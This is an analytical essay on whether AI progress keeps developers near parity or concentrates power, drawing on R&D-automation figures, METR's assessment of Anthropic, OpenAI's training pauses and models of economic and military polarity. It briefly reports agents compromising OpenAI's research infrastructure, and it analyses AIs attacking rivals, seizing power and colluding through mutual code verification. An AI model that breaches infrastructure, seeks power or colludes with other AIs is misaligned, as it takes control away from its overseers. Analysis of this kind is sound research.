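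Software is only one of the feedback loops that could accelerate progress. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, add a loop in which AI also improves chip technology and a "full-stack" loop in which it also expands chip production. They expect acceleration through software to concentrate power in one country or company, and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many countries and industries. One company could improve software in its own data centres without new factories, but chip production needs machines, materials and expertise from many suppliers. A full-stack explosion would therefore restore some of the mutual dependence that Hanson expected.

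### What one would have to measure

In these models, whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on the share of progress that developers have in common, the speed of copying, and the returns to research effort. Researchers can estimate all three to some extent.

The share of common progress matters most when the pace is rising. A leader's stock of secret ideas must then grow as fast as the pace does, or its time lead will shrink. If L is the time lead at the follower's current pace and g is the rate at which that pace grows, the leader can keep its time lead constant only if

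leader's progress = (1 + L × g) × follower's progress.

Suppose the pace doubles every year, which makes g about 0.69 per year, and the lead is four months, or a third of a year. To keep that lead, the leader must make 23 per cent more progress than the follower. If everything else is public, about 19 per cent of the leader's progress has to be secret. If the pace doubles every three months, that share rises to 48 per cent. Kokotajlo's figure of 30 per cent for a single company would preserve a four-month lead if the pace doubled no faster than about every six and a half months.

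If progress is fully independent, the leader meets this condition without extra effort to hoard, because its better AI speeds up its own research. One could check which situation is closer to reality by comparing how many of the important improvements in a new frontier model came from published work with how many its developer found and kept secret. Outsiders see only part of this, since a secret method usually becomes known only when someone else discovers or describes it.

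Copying has a similar effect to publication, but with a delay. If a follower can reproduce every advance c months after the leader makes it, the follower is never more than c months behind. If capability doubles every D months, the leader is at most 2^(c/D) times as capable as the follower. With a copying delay of three months, this limit is 1.4 when capability doubles every six months and 8 when it doubles every month. If copying also became six times faster, the limit would stay at 1.4. The useful measurement is therefore the copying delay divided by the doubling time.

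It is unclear whether copying would speed up as much as discovery. One commenter on Kokotajlo's 2019 post thought that a follower that stole the leader's code would still find a lead of 0.3 years hard to close, because its engineers would need time to learn to use the code well. But another expected automated testing to speed up this learning along with everything else. A training run that takes a fixed number of months would be a harder delay to reduce, unless followers found the kind of workaround that Eth and Davidson describe for leaders.

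The returns to research effort are harder to measure, because developers have added researchers and chips at the same time. If algorithms improved quickly mainly because more chips allowed more experiments, crediting the researchers would overstate what AI researchers could achieve without more chips. An experiment that increased research labour while holding computing power fixed would be more informative than the historical trend.

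Past lags cannot yet show which theoretical model is most accurate, because the models differ mainly in what they predict when the pace of progress changes, and it has clearly changed only once since 2023. The yearly gain on Epoch's index rose from 6 points to 14 in late 2024, and the Chinese lag then fell from 14 months for GPT-4 to an average of about six and a half months for later models. That is close to the six months expected if progress were fully shared, because the lead in points would stay constant but take less time to close. But one early lag is a poor baseline, especially since Chinese developers were only beginning to build such models in 2023 and might have caught up at the old pace too.

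A further acceleration would be a better test because the main competitors are now well established. If the pace of progress doubled and the Chinese lag fell from about six months to three, that would suggest that most progress is shared or that copying speeds up as progress does. If the lag stayed at six months, that would suggest that progress is independent or that the copying delay does not shorten, and the capability gap would grow in either case.

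## Observations of AI-assisted research and the order of the leaders

AI progress may already be accelerating again, at least inside one company. In November 2026 METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with Anthropic's own research. If the leaders get more of this help than their followers, near-parity could end without any follower making a mistake.

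### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL3 means that AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

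Anthropic worked these figures out from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for calculating them and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

The share of research that Claude does also doesn't measure how much it speeds research up. If Claude did 26 per cent of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The gain from that 26 per cent must be smaller, because people still have to supervise the work, but Claude also speeds up some of the much larger share on which it collaborates.

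OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments each than ever before, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown.

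By mid-August OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI delegates, not how many researchers the agents could replace. One agent per researcher, running around the clock, would produce a figure of 3.

OpenAI's spending figures are more useful for comparing leaders with followers. The median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or $150,000 over 250 working days. That is about what a junior researcher earns at DeepSeek. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but a developer with a tenth of its computing power could not easily give its researchers the same help. Epoch AI warned in April that this could widen the gap in capability, though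 it thought the gains then were perhaps noticeable but "not game-changing".

No comparable measurement is available from a follower. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence in general as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A Chinese developer may have automated nearly as much of its research as Anthropic without outsiders knowing.

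### METR's check of Anthropic's pace

METR has become more confident over the year that AI is speeding up Anthropic's work. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

In its next public risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public report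 "overall understates" the acceleration. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the factor was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

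METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, although Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested in May that an unusually large increase in compute might explain one of the strongest results of the spring. METR estimates, again with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, Anthropic's pace without AI would now be about 1.2 times the old one.

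Staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but even accurate ones would be compatible with a doubling. If AI does 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and the other 45 per cent takes as long as before, the whole job takes

0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5

of the time it used to. The slow part soon dominates. At Anthropic, people reviewing code have become one such bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

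The estimated factor of two could be too high because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, where AI may have improved more than elsewhere, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could soon be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, competitors could copy at least part of what Anthropic is doing, so its advantage depends partly on secrecy. A developer can keep its lead as the pace of research rises if its rivals can't copy its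 methods.

A doubled pace does not show that the feedback could sustain itself without growth in computing power. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the doubling, but how much of the progress depended on the usual growth in compute remains open. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months but said it had no confidence in this conclusion.

Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor without people, less than a year away. That extrapolation uses one year of data from one company, and Anthropic reported no work at AL5 in August. However, the forecasters who expected little acceleration did worse. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

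### What a compounding lead would look like

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that an advantage in computing power will turn into a "durable lead" as AI does more of the research. If that is right, the leader's level gap and time lag should both grow as automation increases.

Looking at only AI-assisted research or only the order of the leaders can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose two developers each improve by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the recent pace, and the follower is six and a half months, or 7.6 points, behind. If the leader then doubles its pace, the gap a year later depends on how much the follower has improved.

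| Follower's pace | Level gap after a year | Time lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 22 points | 9 months |
| Doubles six and a half months after the leader's | 15 points | 6.5 months |
| Doubles at the same time as the leader's | 8 points | 3 months |

The lead compounds, with both measures growing, only if the follower's pace stays lower.

Results up to August 2026 do not look like a compounding lead. Chinese models' lag showed no upward trend, and Kimi K3 had just narrowed the gap in capability level.

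But the leaders' public models had not sped up by then either. The record on Epoch's index rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in mid-August 2026, or about 14 points a year, the same as the old pace. Measured from October 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November 2026, the average is nearly 22 points a year, about one and a half times the old pace. The public acceleration depends on a few autumn models, and a test that ends in August would miss it. Zvi makes a similar point about METR's data. The internal models rule out a single jump with the Mythos models and an otherwise unchanged rate, which one could still argue for from the public models alone.

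The next Chinese models will be more informative. If the usual lag of six and a half months holds, one of them should match Fable 5.2 by late May 2027. If none has by August, the lag will have grown to at least nine months, as in the example when the follower's pace stays the same.

Even then, AI-assisted research would be only one possible cause. Export controls and defences against distillation would hold Chinese developers back even if AI sped up everyone's research equally. Both became stricter in the autumn, just as the leaders' scores jumped. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. A widening gap in chips could produce the same pattern without AI-assisted research.

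American followers offer a cleaner comparison because export controls don't restrict their chips. Google was 5 points behind the leader on Epoch's index in August and 8 points behind in November, which fits a compounding lead, though it had come close to the top in October. In Arena's votes, however, Google has gained on Anthropic and OpenAI. Its best score has risen by 32 points since the March scores that Stanford HAI published, while theirs have each risen by only 4. OpenAI is a poor test case because it has automated much of its own research. It matched Fable 5.2 within about a week, but that is compatible with OpenAI and Fable's developer both having a growing advantage over everyone else.

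Revisions to the indices also make leads harder to measure, and a developer can hold a real advantage for months before releasing a model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR described three Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, all still unreleased when METR wrote. Counting from the end of training would be more accurate, but outsiders rarely know that date.

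### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 offer another way to study the order of the leaders. If the leader's advantage compounds, a pause should set the leader back considerably, because it loses both the progress it would have made and the help its next model would have given.

On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with heavy restrictions and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Other research continued, and most of the computing power still used for Astra-class models before 7 August went to testing safety and security improvements.

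On 7 August OpenAI further restricted work on Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of graphics processors working on Astra-class models fell by another 59 per cent. The number working on other models rose by 17 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the reduction. OpenAI concludes that when a company restricts one model, computing power will naturally move to other uses.

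The two-week pause was too short to show up in the rankings. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress adds about half a point on Epoch's index. Twice that pace would add about one point, which is still within Epoch's margin for a tie.

Anthropic had taken the lead in June, before the pause, so the pause did not cause OpenAI to lose first place. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, a little over four months after its previous record-holder, GPT-5.5 Pro. The interval between o1 and o3 was similar, even though there was no such pause between them. Two rivals, Moonshot and xAI, released strong models in July and August, but they must have started training them earlier. By late October, OpenAI shared first place with Anthropic.

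OpenAI paused training again in September and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the model planned for October. Anthropic gained most clearly in this period, taking sole first place with Fable 5.2 on 11 November until GPT-6.2 Astra caught up just over a week later. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra is weak evidence that the September pause had ended, because OpenAI could have done most of the training before the pause. Without a score for GPT-6.1 Astra, it is also unclear whether OpenAI would have led in October if it had released that model.

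Anthropic continued training models after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry on 12 September to slow the improvement of AI models. The training runs that METR describes continued through the autumn, and at least one finished after his call.

### Whether longer pauses would preserve near-parity

If only the leaders paused, their rivals would have time to catch up, which would keep the race close. Gaining 14 points a year, Moonshot would have needed four and a half months to make up its mid-August deficit of 5 points, and Google would have needed about as long. Moonshot might need longer, though, because followers that rely on distillation would have no better models to learn from.

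If all developers paused for three months, their order and the gaps in capability between them would stay the same, but every follower would reach the leader's current level three months later than it otherwise would. The measured time lag would grow by three months even though nobody had pulled ahead. Researchers looking for a compounding lead would have to subtract the length of the pause from the lag.

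The companies' proposals fall somewhere between these cases. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist had already asked companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory. Supporters disagreed about the means. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports that Amodei wanted both government regulation and cooperation among companies, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that companies would pace themselves.

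An agreement among American companies alone would keep their order roughly fixed while Chinese developers narrowed the gap. That would conflict with Anthropic's call in May for policies that might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. A global pause would avoid this conflict, and in June Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let countries verify one. But a global pause would also benefit Anthropic more than most developers, since it favors whoever is ahead when it begins. This gives those who are behind a reason to refuse, though it doesn't make the safety argument for a pause wrong.

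Much would also depend on what the pause covered. OpenAI moved its processors to other models within a week, and a ban on only large training runs would similarly let companies keep using AI agents for smaller experiments. The developers with the most computing power could then find more improvements than anyone else during the pause and use them all in their first training run afterwards. The public rankings would stay the same for months while the gap between the next models grew.

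## Strategic and economic models: from near-equal models to several powers

Two countries with equally good AI models can still differ greatly in power, because a model needs chips, factories and sometimes an army before it gives anyone control over others. Whether near-parity leads to a multipolar outcome therefore depends on how the quality of models turns into wealth and force. A researcher at RAND, an American research organization, has modelled the link to wealth, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have modelled the link to force.

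### RAND's model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) examines when an early lead in AI lasts and when it fades. A leader has a *decisive economic advantage* when its advantages reinforce one another, so that the gap keeps widening and no policy available to the follower can close it in time. This differs from a decisive strategic advantage because great wealth alone does not let a country coerce others.

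The model contains a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or a bloc. It tracks the gaps between them in technology (x), in deployment, meaning how much of the economy's work AI does (z), and in hardware (h). Each gap is a difference between logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much as the follower. After the initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

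change in x = λx·x + β·(the smaller of z and h)

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(any excess of z over h)

change in h = μ·(income gap) + λh·h

| Symbol | Meaning | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Rate at which the technology gap grows or shrinks by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same rate for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same rate for the hardware gap | about −0.37 to −0.10 |
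| β | How much wider use improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A negative λ means that imitation and catching up shrink the gap. A positive λx means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI further, as in an intelligence explosion. But a lead can also become durable when λx is negative. If hardware is plentiful, this happens when

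βρ > λx·λz.

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by about 20 per cent a year if left alone. The right-hand side is then 0.04, so the lead grows if β and ρ are both slightly above 0.2. Use then improves the leader's AI, and the improvement leads to more use, faster than the follower can copy it.

If hardware is scarce, use can't expand so freely, and the lead grows only when

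βμ > λx·(λh + μ).

Here the leader has to earn more, buy more hardware, use more AI and learn from it. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, all three gaps shrink by about 15 per cent a year, with β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the gap would widen, since 0.08 is more than 0.0225. With scarce hardware, the leader's own shortage of chips keeps the gap bounded, since 0.01 is less than 0.015.

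The second loop requires a lot of investment. If β is 0.5, and the technology and hardware gaps shrink by about 15 and 20 per cent a year, μ must exceed 0.046. On Sytsma's scale, that means spending more than 4 per cent of national income on AI infrastructure every year. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was a few tenths of a per cent of global income in late 2025.

### What the simulations found

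Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table and ran the model 4,000 times. The runs varied in the length of the leader's head start and in how quickly investment responded to productivity. These were the outcomes after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start and investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below hundredfold | Leader's income reaches 100 times follower's |
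|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months, slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months, fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months, slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A hundredfold gap in income would be overwhelming. If the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten. In the middle column, the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's after 20 years. Few people would call that dominance, although the gap was still widening.

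The percentages depend mostly on the range chosen for λx, so they are not forecasts. Five eighths of that range is positive, and in this model a positive λx always widens the gap. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should therefore have had a positive λx. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had one, so roughly 78 per cent of the runs with a positive λx reached that gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest.

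The result thus depends heavily on takeoff, but more on its form than its speed. If the follower trails by a fixed lag on an exponential path, the logarithmic gap stays constant at any speed. λx is positive only if progress feeds on itself and the leader keeps some of the gains. Sytsma derived the upper limit of 0.5 by assuming that only the leader automates AI research, that software then improves four times as fast, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a lasting gap. If a twentieth remained, the same calculation would give about 0.1. Anthropic and OpenAI have both automated much of their research, so the lower figure may better fit the race between them.

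In this model, near-parity at the start delays divergence but does not prevent it, so the follower has to use the extra time to change something else. A longer head start hardly changed how often the gap closed, but it made hundredfold gaps more common. The equations also imply that halving every initial advantage halves every later gap on the logarithmic scale, so a hundredfold income gap would become a tenfold one.

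Sytsma tested two ways for the follower to restrain the leader once the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. A medium-strength attempt to restrict the leader's technology, hardware and investment prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of cases with a negative λx, but in only 6 per cent of cases with a positive one. Limiting where the leader could sell its AI prevented the gap in 15 per cent and under 1 per cent of cases, respectively. Acting earlier generally helped. In the present race, however, the leader holds the most obvious tool for restricting hardware, which is control of advanced chips.

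The model omits alliances, military force and political reactions. It also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, although Sytsma shows that divergence could still occur, at a different pace, if this assumption were relaxed. Even with a positive λx, hundredfold gaps took about ten years on average to appear, which is slow compared with a takeoff lasting days or weeks. The model was not built to study such a rapid takeoff.

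### When several AIs could attack one another

In "The Polarity Problem", Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare attack time with the time lag plus defence time. They leave out the length of the takeoff because they assume it is the same for every AI and so cancels out. They conclude, against Bostrom, that the shape of the takeoff doesn't affect how many powers survive.

This conclusion is fragile, because faster AI would probably also attack and defend faster. Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 10, and the second AI is 15 days behind. The defence is ready on day 25, before the attack, so both AIs survive. If faster AI halves the attack and defence times but the lag stays the same, the attack comes on day 15 and the defence is not ready until day 20. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter if the chance of winning depended on relative capability.

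The lag alone can decide the outcome if it is longer than the attack time, because the leader then strikes before the follower can act. In one illustration, the lag is probably months while attacks and defences take days, which makes the chance of a unipolar outcome at least 92 per cent. Those inputs are invented, but the American lead over China is also a matter of months. Among the top American companies, the lag has sometimes been about a week, so their survival would depend much more on whether attack is quicker than defence.

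Cybersecurity research suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides make little effort, but that defenders may gain it when both make more. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has a 10 per cent chance of repairing the flaw that the attacker will use. If the defender finds nine, that chance rises to 90 per cent.

In the richer versions of the model, the AIs decide whether an attack is worth the risk. A leader that expects no attack on itself should strike if

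p × V + (1 − p) × F > N,

where p is the chance of victory and V, F and N are the values it places on victory, failure and leaving its rivals alone. If these values are 100, 0 and 60, the leader attacks one rival when its chance of winning exceeds 60 per cent. Against five rivals it must defeat all of them. If the outcomes were independent, it would need a chance of about 90 per cent against each.

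More AIs therefore make a multipolar outcome more likely. Uncertainty about who is ahead also does, since an AI that might be behind has more reason to defend itself and less reason to attack. Near-parity creates this uncertainty, and developers that keep their best models private add to it. But if several models share a flaw because one was trained on another's outputs, a leader could defeat them all with the same attack.

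Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect AIs to attack nearly always if the penalty for failure is small. One possible penalty is losing trade with the intended victim, which would restrain near-equal models less than Hanson's specialized systems.

These results assume that AIs seek power and cannot make binding agreements. A follower that made concessions would have no guarantee against a later attack, so it might prefer to fight. Peace among several AIs would be more likely if they could make binding agreements or if trade were valuable enough.

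### Identical models with unequal power

Suppose two countries, A and B, have exactly the same model, so there is no level gap or time lag between them. But A has enough chips to run a million copies at once, and B can run only 100,000. Suppose also that an attack takes 10 million copy-days of work and a defence takes 3 million, where a copy-day is the work one copy does in a day.

| Country | Copies | Time to prepare an attack | Time to prepare a defence |
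|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 10 days | 3 days |
| B | 100,000 | 100 days | 30 days |

If both start on the same day, A attacks on day 10, when B's defence is only a third complete. A wins even though defence takes less than a third as much work as attack. B would be safe only if defence took less than a tenth as much.

The advantage is smaller if copies can't do all the work in parallel. If A also needed 60 days to move equipment or recruit people, its attack would take 70 days and B's defence would be ready in time. A may also have other uses for its chips, such as serving customers. If it could spare only a tenth of them, it would have no more attackers than B had defenders.

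A tenfold difference in computing power is realistic. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened export controls. Public rankings of models don't reflect this difference because they compare individual answers, not how many answers each side can produce.

Industrial capacity can offset a country's shortage of chips or add to the disadvantage. A country with many robot factories can turn a good design into machines sooner than one with only the design. A writer quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, accepts that AI is important but doubts that it will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. He argues that to come out ahead, the United States should build more power supply, revive manufacturing and help companies and workers use AI.

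Companies may also refuse to let their government use their models. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk while American forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran. Segal writes that the Communist Party clearly controls technology companies in China, even though their interests sometimes differ from its own. A Chinese model that trails by six months might therefore reach soldiers sooner than a better American one.

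Private funding gives American AI companies some independence from the state. Private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal warns that companies with superintelligence might be able to seize power. A company that did so would itself be a pole, and near-parity between companies would then matter far more than it does while states control the armies.

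### From near-parity to a single power

In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman considers a singleton overwhelmingly likely to last once it exists, whereas a multipolar world may or may not be stable. If a singleton does last, even a small yearly risk of a multipolar world collapsing into one adds up. With a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming permanently unipolar, a multipolar world has only about a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years.

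A merger or nationalization could change the balance without any improvement in AI. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. If five American companies split the American share equally, each would have as much as all of China. A government that took over all five would have five times as much as China. There would still be two powers, unless a fivefold advantage were enough to dominate China, but five independent developers would immediately become one.

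Leaders could also agree to share chips or slow down together. Such a pact need not threaten anyone, and its members could remain rivals in other respects. It would create a singleton in Bostrom's sense if its members set up a body that could enforce its decisions on all of them and on everyone outside. Near-parity makes such a pact easier to accept, because no member has to take a clearly inferior position. But it also makes cheating more tempting, since a small secret gain could put a member ahead.

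The AI systems might cooperate with one another without their owners' involvement. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that favours exploring decentralized futures, discusses AI agents that can read one another's code to verify that the others will keep a promise, and presents this as a way for many actors to work together without a central authority. But if powerful AIs used the same method to agree on and enforce common goals, they would amount to one power. Similar scores are poor evidence that this would happen, because two models can be equally good at programming and have different goals. Models trained on one another's outputs might have more in common than their scores show.

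A faster takeoff would have mixed effects on these routes. A takeoff lasting weeks might leave companies and governments too little time to negotiate a merger or a treaty. A government could order a takeover more quickly, and AI systems might reach agreements faster still.

### How a follower could stay independent

A country doesn't need an equal model to avoid domination if it can deter its rival in other ways. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that China might attack American data centres or chip factories if it believed that the United States was about to build superintelligence. Beijing might prefer limited strikes or cyberattacks to permanent subordination. The threat could deter Washington even if Chinese models were a year behind, because older weapons can still destroy these facilities. But the article also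 warns that superintelligence might neutralize nuclear deterrents, perhaps through cyberattacks. The threat therefore has to deter the leader before it reaches that point, which is harder if takeoff is too fast for the follower to notice and respond.

Alliances can protect countries that have no frontier developer. According to Segal, the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to gain an advantage in some part of the AI supply chain. Several American allies already have one, since leading AI chips depend on companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. An ally that can withhold machines or chips has some influence over the leader, even if its own models are weak. This is the same mutual dependence as in the specialization argument, but between countries.

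Open-weight models give a follower another kind of independence, because a government that has downloaded one can keep running it if the developer or the developer's government cuts off access. Stealing the weights of a closed model would go further by eliminating the lag on the day of the theft. Neither downloading nor stealing a model gives the follower more chips, but smuggling can. According to Anthropic, American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China.

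Copied models also go out of date. A thief who gets a new model every six months can fall up to six months behind, which matters more the faster capability grows. In a slow takeoff, open weights, smuggling and alliances could keep many countries independent for years, but in a fast one, a country would probably need a deterrent already in place.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published two scenarios in May 2026 to argue for stricter controls on chips and distillation. In one, the United States closes the loopholes, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, with the lead still growing. All the leading developers are American. China doesn't match the abilities of the new 2028 models until 2029 or 2030, and its AI companies sell to few countries outside a small group of autocracies. The American lead attracts allies and skilled workers, who strengthen it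 further.

In the other scenario, controls stay weak and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces, so the balance of power shifts towards Beijing even though its models are slightly worse. Chinese companies also win customers abroad with cheap data centres and models that are good enough.

Like the example of A and B, the second scenario separates models from power, but with adoption in place of chips. It also resembles the present more closely, since Chinese models already trail by about half a year. Anthropic rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects a continuing contest, so neither scenario is strictly unipolar. But a lead that keeps growing through AI-assisted research could become decisive, and the paper does not say where that growth would stop.

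Anthropic, an interested party, gives no probabilities for its two scenarios, which also leave out plausible combinations such as a large American lead in models with faster Chinese adoption. The paper still makes a serious argument against near-parity. In a close race, companies may release models before testing them properly, and governments may hesitate to impose rules for fear of falling behind.

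### Kahl's asymmetric bipolarity

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, says the most plausible result is an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the United States leads in the most advanced models and services while China gains ground in cheap models for the rest of the world and in AI for machines and factories. He thinks President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese customers makes this more likely. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races between the two countries, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organizations and to shape the world's technology.

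A world with two such powers could still count as multipolar, but Kahl's argument relies on each country leading in something the other can't easily take over, not on their models being equal. This makes it closer to Hanson's argument from specialization than to the argument from near-parity.

Kahl assumes that a lead in one area does not automatically bring a lead in the others. Anthropic expects the opposite, because better AI would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials and widen the lead across many technologies. Which view is right depends partly on takeoff speed. As long as factories take years to build, China's industrial strength is hard to overcome. If AI could design and build much better factories within months, a lead in models might spread to industry before China could respond.

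Segal also calls today's AI world bipolar. He expects that the middle powers will never catch up if AI can rapidly improve itself but still needs enormous amounts of energy, chips and money. On that view, a faster takeoff would rule out a world with many independent powers, even if the United States and China both remained.

### The case for and against multipolarity

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that people have examined the risks of rivalry more closely than the risks of putting one organization in charge, though it does not claim that a multipolar outcome is more likely or necessarily better. A world controlled by one AI has a single point of failure, whereas independent actors may be able to check one another. The essay uses a model from computer security, the seL4 microkernel. This operating system core gives each component access only to what it needs, so a break-in at one point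 doesn't expose everything. The comparison is limited because engineers assign permissions inside seL4, and nobody can assign them to rival states.

The essay also describes the dangers of a multipolar future. Actors who each pursue their own interest can end up with a result that none of them wants, as in an arms race. A technology that lets one small group kill very large numbers of people becomes more dangerous as more groups hold it. The essay suggests that AI agents might make cooperation easier by finding partners, negotiating deals and checking that everyone complies. It also argues that its preferred future is easier to reach in a slow takeoff, which would give smaller actors more time to catch up.

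Near-parity somewhat strengthens the case for a multipolar future. If two evenly matched AIs were in conflict, even much weaker humans might decide the outcome by helping one of them. But this requires at least one AI worth helping. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope that a tenth of a large population of AIs would side with humanity assumes that the AIs' values vary independently. If all developers used similar methods and those methods failed, every AI might be hostile to humans. If the AIs' values were perfectly correlated and each had a ten per cent chance of siding with humanity, the chance that at least one of ten would do so would still be ten per cent.

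### Published probabilities

Numerical forecasts of a multipolar outcome are scarce. Traders in a small play-money prediction market, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, put the chance that a single superintelligence will stay unrivalled long enough to become more powerful than any single government at 64 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent is only a rough estimate of the chance of a multipolar outcome, because an AI could be stronger than each government and still be unable to defeat several together.

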